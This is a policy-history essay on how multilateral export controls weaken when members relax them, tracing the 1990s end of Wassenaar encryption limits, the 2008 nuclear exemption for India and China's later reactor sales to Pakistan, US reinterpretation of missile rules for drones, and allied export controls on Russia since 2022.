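The United States wanted to leave Russia out in 1994 because of its arms sales to Iran, but the Europeans wanted it included for the sake of legitimacy. Because the regime decides by consensus, membership gave Russia the power to stop the lists from keeping up with technology. This became a problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia has since blocked several major additions to the lists. It has also reportedly used the information that members share to gather intelligence, according to Mariani's consultancy briefing, *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

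Like-minded members have worked around this by discussing new controls at Wassenaar and then adopting them in national law. Spain restricted exports of quantum computers with more than 34 qubits (their basic units of information), and the Netherlands and Japan restricted advanced chipmaking tools in 2023. Britain and Canada adopted similar controls on several technologies in 2024. SIPRI reports that controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing have since entered national and EU rules.

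The workaround is possible because Wassenaar never required members to decide jointly on sales. Governments have always been able to license exports without American approval, and they can also coordinate stricter controls without Russian approval. But countries that rely on the Wassenaar lists do not automatically control the new items, and exporters may face different rules in each country.

Some commentators have proposed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia. SIPRI notes that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little traction. Excluding Russia would make it easier to add items to the control list, but a member could still sell those items to a buyer that another member had refused.

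## The collapse of export limits on encryption software in the 1990s

In December 1998 the United States persuaded Wassenaar's other members to limit exports of strong mass-market encryption software, which scrambles messages and files so that only someone with the right key can read them. The members dropped that limit two years later, and by then the United States had given up most of its own. Anyone who has an encryption program can copy it and send it abroad at almost no cost, so these limits are the closest historical case to controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

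### What key length means and why governments limited it

A digital key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). An eavesdropper who lacks the key can try every possible one until the message becomes readable, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) estimated that a personal computer in 1992 could crack such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. An intelligence agency with many fast machines could search much faster, but even it could not try every 128-bit key.

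Officials hoped that a limit on key length would separate civilian products from military ones. It did this badly, because banks need the same encryption for billion-dollar transfers that governments need for top-secret messages.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had the most to lose. Its deputy director told Congress in *Statement for the Record* (McNamara, 1999) that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and that lifting the controls at once would hasten the day when adversaries encrypted theirs. Even if the NSA could decrypt a message, it might do so too late for the contents to be useful. The agency also valued the licensing process because applications showed it what companies were exporting, to whom and for what purpose.

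Even weak encryption could hinder the NSA if enough people used it. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, and it cannot easily sort messages it has to decrypt first. The police worried more narrowly that criminals would encrypt their calls and files, making court-approved wiretaps and searches useless.

### From munitions to commercial goods

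For decades American law treated encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer, and getting one could take months. The department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere. The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and separate domestic and export versions were expensive, so companies often left strong encryption out of the products they sold at home too.

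In 1991 CoCom exempted mass-market and public-domain software, including encryption, from its controls. Most members applied the exemption, but the United States kept its own stricter rules, according to *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005). William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later said that CoCom had meant to exempt ordinary software for personal computers and had exempted encryption by accident. The Wassenaar Arrangement kept the exemption, but Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States declined to apply it to encryption.

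Washington relaxed its own rules in steps. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption exports from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. His order also freed officials from the usual duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the order stated that exports could harm national security even where such products existed.

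For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for an authorized third party to unlock the data. An earlier version, the government's Clipper chip of 1993, had found few buyers. In September 1998 the administration stopped requiring this promise for 56-bit products. It also allowed exports of 128-bit and stronger products to banks, health organizations and online merchants in 46 countries, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records.

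### The limit that Washington won

The Clinton administration knew it could not control encryption alone. "Export control policies without a multilateral approach have little chance of success," Reinsch wrote in testimony for the House Commerce Committee's *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999). David Aaron, Clinton's special envoy on encryption, lobbied other governments to close what Washington saw as the 1991 loophole.

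The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on new encryption controls in Vienna on 3 December 1998. *Export Controls on Cryptographic Goods* (1998), from Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade, sets out the terms. The members lifted controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits, but they limited the exemption for mass-market products, which had covered keys of any length, to keys of up to 64 bits. Public-domain software stayed exempt.

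Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the administration, and McNamara cited it as proof that other countries shared American concerns. But the German economics ministry announced that members had loosened export controls and defeated a demand for special treatment of key-recovery products, according to a press release translated by Möller (1998, *German government press release on Wassenaar*). Canada was already planning a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits. Since Wassenaar leaves licensing to each government, a member could put 128-bit software on its control list, as Washington wanted, and then let almost everyone export it.

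The 64-bit limit would also lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it. The consensus rule, which normally protects listed controls, therefore worked against this one. To keep it, Washington would have to win over all 32 other governments again in December 2000.

### Who relaxed first

Most of the dates below come from Koops.

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | France | Raised the limit for free use at home from 40 to 128 bits and stopped requiring users to deposit keys |
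| April 1999 | European Union | Let mass-market products of any key length move between members on a general licence |
| June 1999 | Germany | Promised not to restrict encryption and to support its spread |
| 1 September 1999 | Germany | Put most mass-market exports under a general licence and let companies judge whether their products qualified |
| 16 September 1999 | United States | Announced that it would allow exports of any key length to most private buyers |
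| January 2000 | United States | Issued the new rules |
| June 2000 | European Union | Ended most controls on exports among its members and to close partners |
| July 2000 | United States | Announced similar treatment for the EU and eight other countries |
| 1 December 2000 | Wassenaar | Removed the 64-bit limit on mass-market products |

The French change is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned use within France, and French companies still needed authorization to export encryption. Germany's general licence came only two weeks before the American announcement, and German officials may have expected the United States to relax its controls, since it had promised in 1998 to review its policy within a year. But Germany had stated its general policy in June, and it had allowed mass-market exports before the Vienna agreement, so it was mostly returning to its earlier practice, while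 the United States was giving up restrictions it had defended for years.

Foreign competition had also grown before Washington relaxed. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University and a security company published an update of an earlier survey of encryption products made outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found the following:

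| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| British products | 119 | 139 |
| German products | 76 | 104 |
| Japanese products | 6 | 18 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used strong algorithms, most of them with keys of 112 bits or more. The researchers judged foreign products as good as American ones on average. An industry coalition, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the work. The researchers found products mainly by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, so some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. They also counted products rather than sales, and a product that few people used would have done little to hinder the NSA.

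Their report does include one clear example of backfill. The German company Brokat broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a US government advisory committee, it soon held half of the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software too.

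Pressure at home probably mattered more to the timing of the American decision. By May 1999, a bill to lift most of the controls had 252 cosponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. The bill had passed five committees when the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, call this a capitulation that saved the administration from a less flexible law. They add that Vice President Al Gore needed Silicon Valley's support in the coming presidential election.

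Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre denied that the Pentagon had lost, saying in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) that his department had written the first draft of the new policy. This may well be true, since officials who expected to lose in Congress had good reason to write the terms themselves. The Pentagon also needed strong encryption in the commercial software it bought, and companies had little reason to include it if they could not export it. Attorney General Janet Reno admitted at the same briefing that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption" as a result of the new policy.

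The order of events suggests that the American relaxation was more a response to the collapse than a cause of it. Most members had exempted mass-market software since 1991, and Germany and Canada had begun to work around the new limit within months of accepting it. In June 2000 the EU relaxed its rules further than the United States had, and Washington followed within weeks. The Commerce Department said openly that it was coordinating its rules with the EU's. This case fits the theory that controls fail first among the followers better than any episode in CoCom's history does.

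The growth of the internet was also a common cause, since every government wanted secure online trade. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by the American privacy group EPIC, found few domestic controls and little support for key recovery. Diffie and Landau give more weight to European anger over ECHELON, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected was used for commercial spying. But the report for the European Parliament that they cite dates from April 1999, after France had changed its policy.

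American policy still had some influence on other governments. EPIC reported in 2000 that the January rules had weakened the position of those who favored strict controls in other countries. Because American companies dominated the world software market, their government's decision probably did more than anyone else's to put strong encryption into the programs ordinary people used.

### Published code and the courts

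Public-domain software, which anyone may freely copy and share, stayed outside Wassenaar's controls throughout. EFA, an Australian internet-rights group, concluded that the exemption seemed to cover at least the free version of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann had written PGP with keys far longer than US export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and dropped the case without explanation.

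The case also exposed a weakness in the American rules. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government did not challenge the book. It maintained that only electronic source code needed a licence, although a reader abroad could scan the book into electronic form.

Three Americans argued in court that the licensing rules violated their right to free speech:

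| Plaintiff | Early rulings | Later rulings and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phil Karn | A Washington court rejected the claim in March 1996 | Karn let the case end after the government changed the rules in 2000 |
| Daniel Bernstein | A California court ruled in December 1996 that the licensing system was unconstitutional | An appeals court agreed by two to one in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case |
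| Peter Junger | An Ohio court ruled in July 1998 that source code was not expressive enough to deserve protection | An appeals court reversed this in April 2000 and sent the case back |

Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm online, and Junger, a law professor, wanted to post course materials. The January 2000 rules let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the Commerce Department. The appeals court then returned Bernstein's case to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government gave repeated assurances that it would not enforce several parts of the rules. The Supreme Court never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish code. Diffie and Landau believe the government was glad to avoid a ruling.

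Open-source software would have made the old rules hard to enforce even if the government had won. An American could publish an operating system without encryption, and programmers abroad could add it. Proprietary software was easier to control because an identifiable company made and sold it.

### The controls that remained

The United States still required companies to submit most strong encryption products for a technical review before exporting them, and to report many sales afterward. It kept its ban on exports to seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Companies could export retail products to other foreign governments without a licence, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), but needed one for other products. From October 2000, most sales to governments in the EU and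 eight partner countries no longer needed a licence. Companies still needed licences to sell high-end routers and switches to most other governments, whose national communications systems were the NSA's main targets.

Hamre said that the Pentagon had opposed the bill in Congress because it would have abolished meaningful reviews and reports. Because these remained in place, the security agencies could still learn how American products worked and where many of them went, though they could no longer keep those products from most buyers. The United States took 18 months to adopt Wassenaar's removal of its 64-bit limit and kept a 30-day review for most exports of the newly freed products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002).

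Outright refusals had been rare even under the old rules. The Commerce Department denied only 20 of the 1,749 licence applications it processed in fiscal year 1999, and 9 of 1,094 the following year. The controls had probably worked mainly by delaying sales and discouraging companies from building strong encryption into their products. Few politicians wanted to restore them. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the effort.

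## The nuclear exemption for India and the new reading of the missile rules

The United States relaxed its encryption controls for nearly every private buyer but its nuclear controls only for India. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to exempt India from a rule that still applied to Pakistan. China then sold Pakistan, its own partner, more reactors without asking for an exemption. In 2020 and 2025 the United States also reinterpreted the international missile rules so it could sell large drones to friendly governments.

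### A group founded because of India

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Safeguards are the inspections and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required safeguards on exported nuclear supplies but did not stop suppliers from selling the know-how for making bomb material. American officials worried that France, which had not signed the treaty, would undercut the other suppliers.

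Kissinger brought France into a group of seven by promising that the group would decide by consensus. The other members were Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. Their first guidelines reflected what France would accept. A seller had to require safeguards on the items it exported, but the buyer could keep inspectors out of its other nuclear sites. The members could not agree on whether to adopt stricter rules, and they did not meet between 1978 and 1991.

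CoCom had united allies against a common enemy, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group included both superpowers. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear program in the 1950s and come to regret it, so it shared the United States' fear of new nuclear powers. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) quotes a participant who recalled that the two superpowers had agreed to keep their rivalry out of the group.

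The Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program, and in 1992 the members adopted the rule that France had resisted. A country without nuclear weapons could now buy reactors, fuel and other specialized nuclear goods only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, which members call full-scope safeguards. Without them, a country could open an imported reactor to inspectors while making plutonium for weapons at another site.

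The rule shut India out of most nuclear trade. The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so under the treaty India counted as a country without nuclear weapons, and it would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. The rule exempted deals that a supplier had agreed on before 1992 and items essential for the safe operation of an existing plant.

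### Russia's fuel for Tarapur

Russia used both exceptions to sell to India. In 1988 the Soviet Union had agreed to build two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, and Russia argued that this sale predated the rule. According to *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (Wagner, 2000), American officials replied that the two governments had reached only an understanding and had not signed an official agreement or exchanged any money. Washington asked for proof of a commercial contract, but Russia provided none and went ahead with the sale.

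In August 2000 Russia also agreed to supply uranium fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, saying the plant needed it for safety. The United States had supplied the fuel until 1980. A State Department official told Wagner that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the safety exception. At a meeting that December, the overwhelming majority of the group's 39 members expressed strong concern, according to *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001). Russia shipped the fuel two months later but suspended supplies in 2004.

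In the view of nearly every other member, Russia had therefore broken the rule before the United States tried to change it. The legal arguments China later used for Pakistan were also familiar by then.

### How Washington won the exemption

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that their countries would pursue full civil nuclear cooperation. Bush wanted India as a partner against a rising China. To sell India reactors, he needed Congress to approve a bilateral agreement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group to grant an exception to its 1992 rule.

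According to Hibbs, Washington at first considered asking the group to set criteria that India would have to meet. It then joined France and Russia, which also wanted to sell India reactors, in insisting on an exception for India alone, without criteria. This simplified the request but left the group with no standard to apply when Pakistan asked for the same treatment.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) met in Vienna in September 2008 to consider an American draft of the exemption for India. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon. They also wanted to ban sales of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, since both processes can produce bomb material. India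 demanded a "clean" exemption with neither condition.

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied governments by phone, and the two-day meeting ran into a third day. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. According to the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2008), China had apparently tried to block the exemption behind the scenes and relented only after Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao. The group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. A diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed the decision, because many delegations felt pressured into it.

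The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell to India for peaceful use in facilities under IAEA safeguards. They must tell each other at every annual meeting which transfers of specialized nuclear items they have approved. The text lists the steps that India had taken or promised in return:

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and placing the civilian ones under safeguards
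- signing an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers of inspection
- withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it
- adopting effective export controls and following the group's own lists and guidelines
- continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and supporting a treaty to end production of bomb material

The text contains no provision for what happens if India breaks these promises. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the exemption only requires members to consult if one of them asks. The group decides by consensus, which made the exemption hard to win and would also let a single member stop the group from withdrawing it and cutting off trade.

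American law was stricter than the exemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that after an Indian nuclear test, the United States would have to stop its own exports unless the president intervened, while other suppliers could continue. France and Russia could then have replaced the American sales with their own.

### A bargain or a surrender

In the *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh welcomed the decision as the end of India's isolation and of "the technology denial regime". Rice called it a big step forward for nonproliferation. The defenders' best argument is that India already had nuclear weapons and would not give them up to buy reactors. The 1992 rule could deny India foreign fuel but could not make it join the NPT. The exemption at least put more of India's civilian plants under inspection and committed the country, a potential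 nuclear exporter, to the group's rules. Defenders also distinguish India from Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Vishwanathan writes in *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the deal would not have passed without India's clean record on such sales.

Critics thought the group had received too little in return. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision "a serious blow" to the nonproliferation regime. India repeated its existing policy on testing instead of signing the treaty that bans tests. The Arms Control Association said the additional protocol would be largely symbolic because India's weapons program would stay closed to inspectors. Many countries had given up nuclear weapons under the NPT partly for access to civilian technology, and India now had most of that access while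 keeping its weapons.

Both sides were partly right. Many of India's promises were useful, but the group could have asked for more. How much more is uncertain, because Singh had risked his government's survival on the deal and Indian opponents were already accusing him of conceding too much.

Other suppliers were ready to use the exemption. France and Russia had negotiated preliminary agreements with India before the Vienna meeting and expected to sign them within weeks. Russia also arranged to supply more uranium for Tarapur. The Bush administration urged Congress to act quickly so that American companies could compete. Congress skipped a 30-day waiting period and approved the bilateral agreement by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. France and Russia had wanted this trade for years and had helped Washington to legalize it, so they were hardly following an American example.

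### China's reactors for Pakistan

China had contracts to build two reactors for Pakistan at Chashma when it applied to join the group in 2004. The Bush administration supported the application despite concern in Congress about this trade, according to Kan's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*.

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), it listed what it still intended to supply under its old agreement with Pakistan. According to Vishwanathan, the list included fuel and lifetime support for the two Chashma reactors, heavy water and safety services for an older plant at Karachi, and fuel and safety services for two research reactors. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports, based on accounts from people who were present, that China said it did not intend to sell any more power reactors.

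China's plans to build two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, became clear in 2010. When members asked for an explanation that year, Chinese officials said only that their exports followed the guidelines. In 2011 they argued that the old agreement covered the new reactors. A diplomat at that year's meeting told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that "that is as far as they feel they need to go". China did not ask for an exemption like India's, according to the nonprofit NTI.

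China's legal case depended on how much a general agreement could cover. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that China's 1986 agreement with Pakistan had no end date and did not limit the number of reactors. Vishwanathan, who traces the Chinese claim to a 1991 agreement, objects that China could not keep enlarging the list it had given in 2004. The group had also decided in 2006 that anyone claiming this exception must produce evidence, such as a commercial contract. China never showed the members any such evidence. It said it had told the IAEA in 2004 about its planned exports, but nobody could check because such reports are confidential.

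China also pointed out that the exported reactors would be under IAEA safeguards, but the 1992 rule required safeguards on all of Pakistan's nuclear sites.

China continued to sell reactors to Pakistan. It built two much larger ones at Karachi, which entered commercial operation in 2021 and 2022. In July 2023 the two countries broke ground on Chashma-5, the seventh Chinese reactor in Pakistan, under a $4.8 billion deal, according to World Nuclear News' *Ground-breaking ceremony held for Pakistan's Chashma 5*.

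### What the precedent changed

The timing suggests that the Indian exemption affected China's decision. Pakistan had been asking for two more reactors since 2004. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, reports that Beijing held back until American, French, Japanese and Russian firms were about to enter the Indian market. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell more reactors but would not announce them until the US-India agreement had final approval. The Obama administration told Congress in 2015 that China and Pakistan had agreed on Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 in 2008 "in response to" that agreement (Rediff, 2016), and it had little reason to exaggerate American responsibility.

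The 2006 account also shows that China planned the sales before the exemption existed. China had worked with Pakistan's civilian nuclear industry since the 1980s and regarded Pakistan as a close ally. China's reactor builders were also looking for foreign customers. By 2017, Hibbs writes, Beijing was preparing for nuclear cooperation with countries from Argentina to Britain. The Karachi reactors were the first exports of its new Hualong One design. By then China had strong reasons to sell whether or not India had an exemption.

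The exemption probably did more to weaken the other members' response. The table compares the disputed sales.

| Sale | Seller's justification | Response of other members |
|---|---|---|
| Russian fuel for Tarapur, 2001 | Safety | Nearly all considered it a violation; Russia suspended supplies in 2004 |
| Russian fuel for Tarapur, 2006 | Safety | Little opposition |
| Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, from 2010 | Agreement made before China joined | Several members asked for explanations; China went ahead |
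| Later Chinese reactors at Karachi | The same | By 2017 the members as a group had stopped pursuing the matter |

The two Tarapur sales come close to a controlled comparison. The seller, the buyer, the plant and the legal argument were the same, but by 2006 the United States had announced its own plan to sell to India. It was poorly placed to lead a campaign against Russian fuel while asking the group to allow much more nuclear trade with India. India also described its need for fuel as urgent in 2006, which may have softened the response.

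Washington had other reasons for restraint with China. It wanted Beijing's help with Iran and North Korea, and a stronger Chinese currency. Expelling China from the group would also have been risky, because China had 60 percent of the reactors under construction worldwide in 2010 and could have exported more sensitive technology from outside the group. These reasons would have existed without the Indian exemption. But Hibbs thought China could reasonably expect something in return for letting it pass, since "it was Washington that started changing the rules".

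The precedent probably hastened the first two sales and reduced the diplomatic damage from them. It explains the reactors that followed much less well.

In 2011 Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues suggested that the group set criteria for civilian nuclear trade with any country that lacked full-scope safeguards. This would have given China and Pakistan a legitimate route to approval and let the group demand something in return. But *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that some participants at a workshop that year thought negotiating such terms would take too much effort to stop a small amount of trade. The other members never agreed on a common response.

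### A stricter rule and a closed door

In June 2011 the group tightened its rules on the most dangerous technology, so the exemption had not led it to relax its controls generally. Buyers of enrichment and reprocessing equipment now had to belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, according to Arms Control Today's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*. They also had to accept comprehensive safeguards. India could not meet these conditions, so the new rules effectively cancelled its "clean" exemption for this technology, as Varadarajan (2011) complained in *NSG ends India's 'clean' waiver*.

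This was part of the bargain behind the 2008 decision. The members were already drafting the NPT condition, and the expectation that they would adopt it helped Washington persuade the holdouts not to insist on a ban in the exemption itself. Rice had also promised Howard Berman, a leading congressman, that winning such a rule would be her "highest priority". The holdouts therefore gave way on reactors and fuel but won a stricter rule on the technology they feared most.

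In November 2010 President Obama announced that the United States would support India's full membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The exemption let India buy nuclear goods, but membership would also give it a say in the rules and a veto over Pakistan's admission. To address concern about the veto, Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later.

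The United States pressed hard for India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and may have won over nearly all the doubters, according to Hibbs, but China still refused. China had linked its vote to its own wish to join the missile regime, which the United States opposed. It later insisted that India sign the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons, which would require India to disarm.

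China had given way in 2008, when an exemption for India might also have helped Pakistan. China had much less to gain from admitting India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and some participants thought it feared that membership would strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. After more than half a decade of dispute, India was still outside the group, and the consensus rule that France had demanded in 1975 now let China veto its admission.

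### Drones and the missile rules

The United States and six partners founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. Members must apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and may approve them only on "rare occasions". Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fall into this category, even when unarmed.

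According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States began asking the other members in 2017 to relax the rules for slower drones, and revised its proposal to meet their objections. In July 2020, although the common rules had not changed, it announced that it would treat selected drones with top speeds below 800 kilometers per hour as less sensitive Category II items. The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. This cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s, according to Reuters (2025).

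Supporters argue that the old rules treated a reconnaissance drone like a nuclear missile and that foreign competitors were taking American sales. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* called the 2025 change modest and argued for more radical reform. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could help justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles.

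There is little evidence that other members have followed the United States. Five years after the first reinterpretation, the Congressional Research Service reported that the United States was the only member to have exported Category I drones, all to fellow members Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The other reported exporters, China and the United Arab Emirates, are outside the regime, although China promised in 1992 to follow its guidelines and the Emirates deny making or exporting such drones. Competition from outside the regime was already one of Washington's reasons for seeking change in 2017, so the American relaxation cannot have started it. Other members may also have had few comparable drones to sell, in which case their restraint is weak evidence of how they would respond to a relaxation covering missiles.

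## Export controls on Russia since 2022

After January 2025 the United States almost stopped adding to its measures against Russia, while the European Union and Britain kept tightening theirs. This reversed the pattern in most of the earlier cases, where the allies wanted looser controls than the United States did.

### How 39 members aligned their controls

Russia could veto new entries on Wassenaar's lists when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so its opponents coordinated outside the regime. The export control agencies of the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States led the effort. Their *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024), published by BIS, describes it as broader and faster than any earlier cooperation of its kind. The Global Export Control Coalition grew to 39 members with substantially similar controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade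 Patterns, Products of Concern Identified for Russia Export Controls Evasion*.

In February 2022 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to many goods that companies abroad made with American technology and wanted to sell to Russia. It gave other governments a reason to join the controls by exempting companies in countries that adopted similar ones. A German manufacturer could therefore deal with its own government, while a competitor outside the coalition might need an American licence. This avoided a repeat of the 1982 quarrel over the pipeline ban. A government that later dropped its controls could lose the exemption, which served as a mild penalty.

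The four agencies then picked out the goods that mattered most on the battlefield. BIS's *Common High Priority List* (2024) contains 50 items that Russia seeks for its weapons, and identifies each by the six-digit code used by customs services worldwide. A short list of customs codes is easier to police than CoCom's technical descriptions, since any bank or freight company can check an invoice against it. Officials also used the codes to find suspicious buyers, and warned exporters about companies outside the coalition that had imported none of the listed goods before the invasion.

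### What the United States stopped doing

Much of the work of controlling exports to Russia is adding companies to lists. The Treasury and State departments freeze the assets of companies they list and forbid Americans to deal with them. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. These lists go out of date quickly. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) gives the example of Tenco Technology, which the Commerce Department listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and officials had to amend the listing both times.

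In *Dropping the Baton* (2025), the Democratic staff of the Senate's banking and foreign relations committees counted announcements of new listings or wider export rules in response to the war. They found 141 between February 2022 and January 2025, about four a month, and none in the next six months. The staff were political opponents of the administration, but their count is based on public announcements. It measures activity rather than effect, and it leaves out fines, arrests and listings under other programs, such as those against cybercrime.

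The administration argued that new sanctions would spoil its chance to negotiate an end to the war. The Senate staff replied that the administration had announced 21 rounds of sanctions on Iran while holding or considering talks with Iran. When asked in June 2025 about European calls for more sanctions, President Trump said, "Let's see them do it first," although the EU and Britain had already imposed more.

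The United States also held back joint action. In February 2025 it negotiated a statement by G7 foreign ministers that linked any further sanctions to whether Russia made good-faith efforts to end the war. In March it reportedly rejected a Canadian proposal for a G7 task force on the "shadow fleet", the tankers with hidden owners that carry Russian oil. It also became less able to negotiate. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that many staff had left BIS, including experts who had worked out earlier agreements with allies.

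The United States did tighten some measures. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. On 22 October the Treasury froze the American assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, two of Russia's largest oil companies, and more than two dozen of their subsidiaries, according to International Trade Insights' *Executive Order 14024*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later defended the lack of further listings by saying this step had been sufficient.

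The ownership rule lasted only weeks. By Koren and Spicher's account, it had added controls on an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone, and China retaliated. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in October 2025, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year and paused export control actions affecting China. From then until late June 2026, it added no company to the Entity List, the longest gap since 2008. Between 2018 and 2024, it had added to the list every 35 days on average. The administration said that about 80 percent of Russia's dual-use imports came from China, so the truce with China also protected many of Russia's suppliers.

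Existing American controls stayed in force, and enforcement continued. In December 2025, *Current State of US Export Controls*, a summary on the legal site Mondaq, still described extensive licence requirements for Russia. The law firm review *2025 in Review*, also on Mondaq, found that rulemaking had slowed but the commitment to enforcement had not weakened. Six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 concerned violations of the Entity List, which the United States had stopped updating.

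### A sanctions law and its waiver

In July 2026 a large bipartisan group of senators tried to make the president do more through the *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026*. In its original form, the bill would have required sanctions on foreigners who knowingly sold Russia computer-controlled machine tools, nitrocellulose for explosives, fiber-optic cable with military uses, or anything on the priority list. It would also have kept existing sanctions on Russia in place. The White House budget office endorsed an amended version in a *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), and Trump signed the law in September.

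On 16 October, Trump waived the Graham Act's measures against Russia, two days before they were to take effect. The waiver covered a 500 percent tariff on Russian goods and sanctions on Russian leaders, major banks and state companies, among other measures, according to MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement*. Earlier sanctions stayed in place, but Trump also waived the provision that stopped the president from lifting them, according to ABC News's *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026).

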